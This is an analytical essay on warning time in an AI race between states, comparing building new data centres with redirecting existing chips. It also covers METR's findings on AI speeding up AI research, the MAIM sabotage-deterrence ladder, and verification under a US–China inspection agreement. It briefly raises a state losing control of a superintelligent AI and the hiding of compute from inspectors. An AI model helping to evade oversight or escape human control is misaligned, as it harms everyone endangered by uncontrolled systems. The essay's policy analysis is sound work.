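A state that lacks computing power has to build data centres before it can train the model it wants, while one that already has enough can move chips from paying customers to one project. The table shows one scenario of each kind. Its figures are illustrative, and several are guesses.

| Stage (months) | Race that needs new data centres | Race that redirects existing ones |
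|---|---|---|
| Build data centres, or clear existing ones of other work | 20 | 1 |
| Train the model | 4 | 4 |
| Turn the model into a decisive capability | 6 | 6 |
| Total from decision to decisive capability | 30 | 11 |
| Detect the race | −9 | −5 |
| Agree that it is a race | −2 | −2 |
| Respond | −4 | −4 |
| Warning time | 15 | 0 |

The construction time is based on Epoch AI's figure of under two years for the largest sites. *America's Superintelligence Project* stresses that essential infrastructure has lead times of years, so a state that also needed power stations or chip factories would probably take longer. For training, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses 100 days. The six months allowed for turning a trained model into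 a decisive capability is the least supported figure, because nobody has ever done this.

In the first race, satellites could show cleared land within a few months, but ordinary companies build data centres too. Nine months gives analysts time to find better evidence, such as an official who can overrule the companies. In the second race, there is nothing new to photograph. The table assumes that analysts learn of it when the training run ends, five months after the decision, and even learning of it then would probably take a well-placed source. Two months for agreement is about as long as Kent's office needed for an ordinary estimate. Four months for the response might cover new export controls, a negotiation, or sabotage that nobody had prepared in advance.

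The warning time depends heavily on how a government chooses to respond. A government with a cyberattack ready might need only a month, which would raise the warning time to 18 months in the first race and 3 in the second. A government that wanted to match its rival by building new data centres would need about 20 months, and would be a month too late even in the first, slower race.

If a state drifts into racing, analysts have no decision from which to measure warning time. By the time they agree that its companies' growth amounts to a race, the companies may have finished most of the construction. The state can then redirect what they have built, which leaves its rivals in the second scenario without the warning they would have had in the first.

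The second scenario fits the United States better than China. Anthropic, which supports American export controls, describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, and public counts of chips support this. Detecting a race in time is therefore harder for Beijing than for Washington. Washington would more likely face the slower race, unless Chinese laboratories rented enough chips abroad or found methods that needed far fewer of them.

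### Faster research and unreleased models

A state that starts behind has to catch up before it can pull ahead. Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones in May 2025, which would make a Chinese race that much longer. That estimate is old, and stealing an American model could eliminate the delay. The same lag is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the leader doubles its pace, a six-month lag is as large a gap as a one-year lag was before.

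Estimates of the lag usually compare models that outsiders can test, but the leading companies have stronger ones that outsiders can't test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways China might handle such a model. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of what it can do. An intelligence service that relied on released models would detect the second race two months late if the delay matched Anthropic's, and might never detect it if the state released nothing.

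Recent figures suggest that research has sped up, which could shorten the warning time itself. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, or 7.1 times as fast. If the new rate held for the nine months to November, OpenAI made as much progress on this measure in that time as it would have made in more than five years at the old rate.

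Dividing the months in the table by seven would be a mistake, because the faster trend is less than a year old and may reflect a single jump rather than a lasting increase in speed. gw's explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and drew on computing power that it had not been able to use. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code or solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

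Even gw's explanation should worry a warning analyst, because an outsider who extrapolated from OpenAI's record at the start of 2026 would have expected slow progress and been badly wrong within months.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Such an acceleration would most directly affect the stage after training, when a state would use its new model to do further research. If that stage took three months instead of six, the warning time would fall to 12 months in the first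 race and to minus 3 months in the second.

The interval could shrink further if each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that an extrapolation she calls naive would then give superintelligence within a year. Research could still run short of chips or good ideas, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

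AI that speeds up research does not make pouring concrete or building electrical transformers much faster, at least for now. As research gets faster, construction takes up a larger share of the total time, and the warning a state's rivals get depends more on whether it still needs to build something.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage to discourage anyone from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason in it that a state that builds a superintelligent AI endangers every other state if it loses control of the AI, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a strong motive to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects them to do so should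 not start.

The rivals' options form a ladder:

- They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
- They covertly steal the model or degrade its training, so that it turns out disappointing.
- They openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- They attack the same targets with missiles or other physical means.
- They widen the conflict, for example by threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI.

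Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this is already the situation between the great powers, because spying and sabotage are much easier than defending against them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives them some support, describing a warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable the leading data centres for months. A state could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and his co-authors say that construction might then take three to five times as long. That would stretch the 20 months in the table to between five and eight years, during which rivals could watch the excavation or sabotage it.

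Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so it can work even if the attack is a surprise. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished, so it can work only if someone notices the project in time. It therefore works best against the first kind of race and worst against the second.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the main objection to the scheme and gives four reasons for doubting that rivals can see enough:

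- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. DeepSeek's R1 depended partly on better algorithms, which no satellite can see.
- A breakthrough could come faster than a rival can collect and confirm the evidence.
- Many laboratories at many sites do the work, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, and either can provoke the other side.

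The article adds that a state would have good reason to understate its progress, since an apparent laggard is less likely to suffer sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. It proposes first spying on the developers, and says that a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service, would be enough to do this at most companies. A spy who can read researchers' messages will learn about their algorithms as well as their chips, which weakens the first objection. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They suggest that AI systems could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was developing a dangerous model, which would protect commercial secrets. They call this idea speculative.

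Their answers about speed are less convincing. They are most worried about AI that carries out AI research with no human involvement, as distinct from AI that assists human researchers. Outsiders might see no sign of the change from one to the other. METR's team had Anthropic's cooperation, internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. After 11 weeks it could only estimate that the acceleration was between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less evidence, and 11 weeks is longer than the time for agreement given in the table.

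According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably harder to penetrate than American ones, whose security it calls shockingly lax. Washington might therefore need to rely on signs of construction, which emerge slowly, while Beijing could learn more from human sources and intercepted messages. That would partly offset Beijing's greater difficulty in detecting redirected chips.

### Acting too early or too late

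AI Frontiers gives examples of overestimating and underestimating a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

Missing a race could do more harm than a false alarm, but a false alarm does more harm as the response escalates. Suppose a miss would do 100 units of harm. If covert sabotage in response to a false alarm would do 25 units, the usual threshold rule justifies it only when the chance of a race is above 20 per cent. Missile strikes might start a war between nuclear powers, and if a mistaken strike would do 300 units of harm, the chance of a race has to exceed 75 per cent. Both thresholds are too low if the response might fail, and sabotage may only delay a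 project.

The harm from a miss depends on what one believes about AGI. An official who thinks a rival's lead would be temporary might put the harm at 20 units instead of 100, and would then approve the same sabotage only if the chance of a race were at least 56 per cent. Two officials could therefore agree on all the evidence about Chinese data centres and still disagree about whether to act.

Short warning makes the choice harder. In the first race, a government could spend six months looking for better evidence and still have nine left. In the second, it has no time to do so and must either act on weak evidence or risk being too late. AI Frontiers describes a possible spiral in which each side considers striking first because it expects the other to do the same. Soviet leaders feared the Pershing missiles in 1983 because they would have had so little warning of an attack. A scheme that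 depends on sabotage is least stable when warning is shortest, and warning will probably get shorter as research speeds up.

### What agreed inspection would change

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's computing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move almost all of them into data centres where the other side's auditors can see how they are used. The monitoring equipment would need another one to two years of development.

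Inspection of this kind would help most with the second race. Inspectors might detect a large training run at an audited site within a month instead of five. Officials should also agree sooner, because it is easier to judge whether the other side has broken a rule than what its leaders intend. If detection and agreement each took a month, the warning time in the second race would rise from zero to five months.

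The auditors would need to see a lot of detail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that checking only totals would be enough, such as the computing power that went into a model or the share of chips used for training. Someone would also have to decide whether an odd reading was a violation or an accounting error, so inspections would not end disputes about evidence.

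A state could also keep some chips out of the inspected sites. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of it. The forecasters assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. American analysts might well suspect a diversion without having evidence that meets this high standard.

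In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and in one branch a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000. Epoch AI estimated that an American national project might assemble 27 million and use them for 100 days on one training run. The table shows how long a hidden project would need to do the same amount of computation.

| Hidden share of world computing power | H100-equivalents | Time to match the 100-day run |
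|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 37 years |
| 0.25% (the scenario's hidden project) | 500,000 | 15 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 2.6 years |

The AI Futures Project's own, more detailed analysis gives a similar impression. By Astral Codex Ten's account, a hidden project with about 1.5 per cent of the chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

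That conclusion depends on keeping better methods away from the hidden project. The plan relies mostly on adding chips for progress and holds back research on algorithms, because a hidden project can learn a new algorithm much more easily than it can acquire a million chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked what would happen if someone found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments could then run it in secret on a modest number of chips. Half a million H100-equivalents are also far more useful for running a finished model than for training a new one, so a stolen model could make a small hidden share matter much sooner than the table implies.

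The agreement might not last. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also see about a 48 per cent chance that, once made, it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Inspectors in Iran lost access to the bombed sites when outsiders most needed to know what was there, and a state that meant to race could likewise expel its auditors.

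If a government expelled the inspectors and redirected its chips on the same day, its rivals would know at once. With no delay for detection or agreement, the second race would give seven months of warning. The interval might be shorter by then, because both sides would have spent years adding chips under the deal and each could turn a much larger stock to research than it has today. To discourage violations, the plan places each side's newest data centres where the other can reach them, so that a state that broke the agreement could expect to lose the machines it needed for the race.
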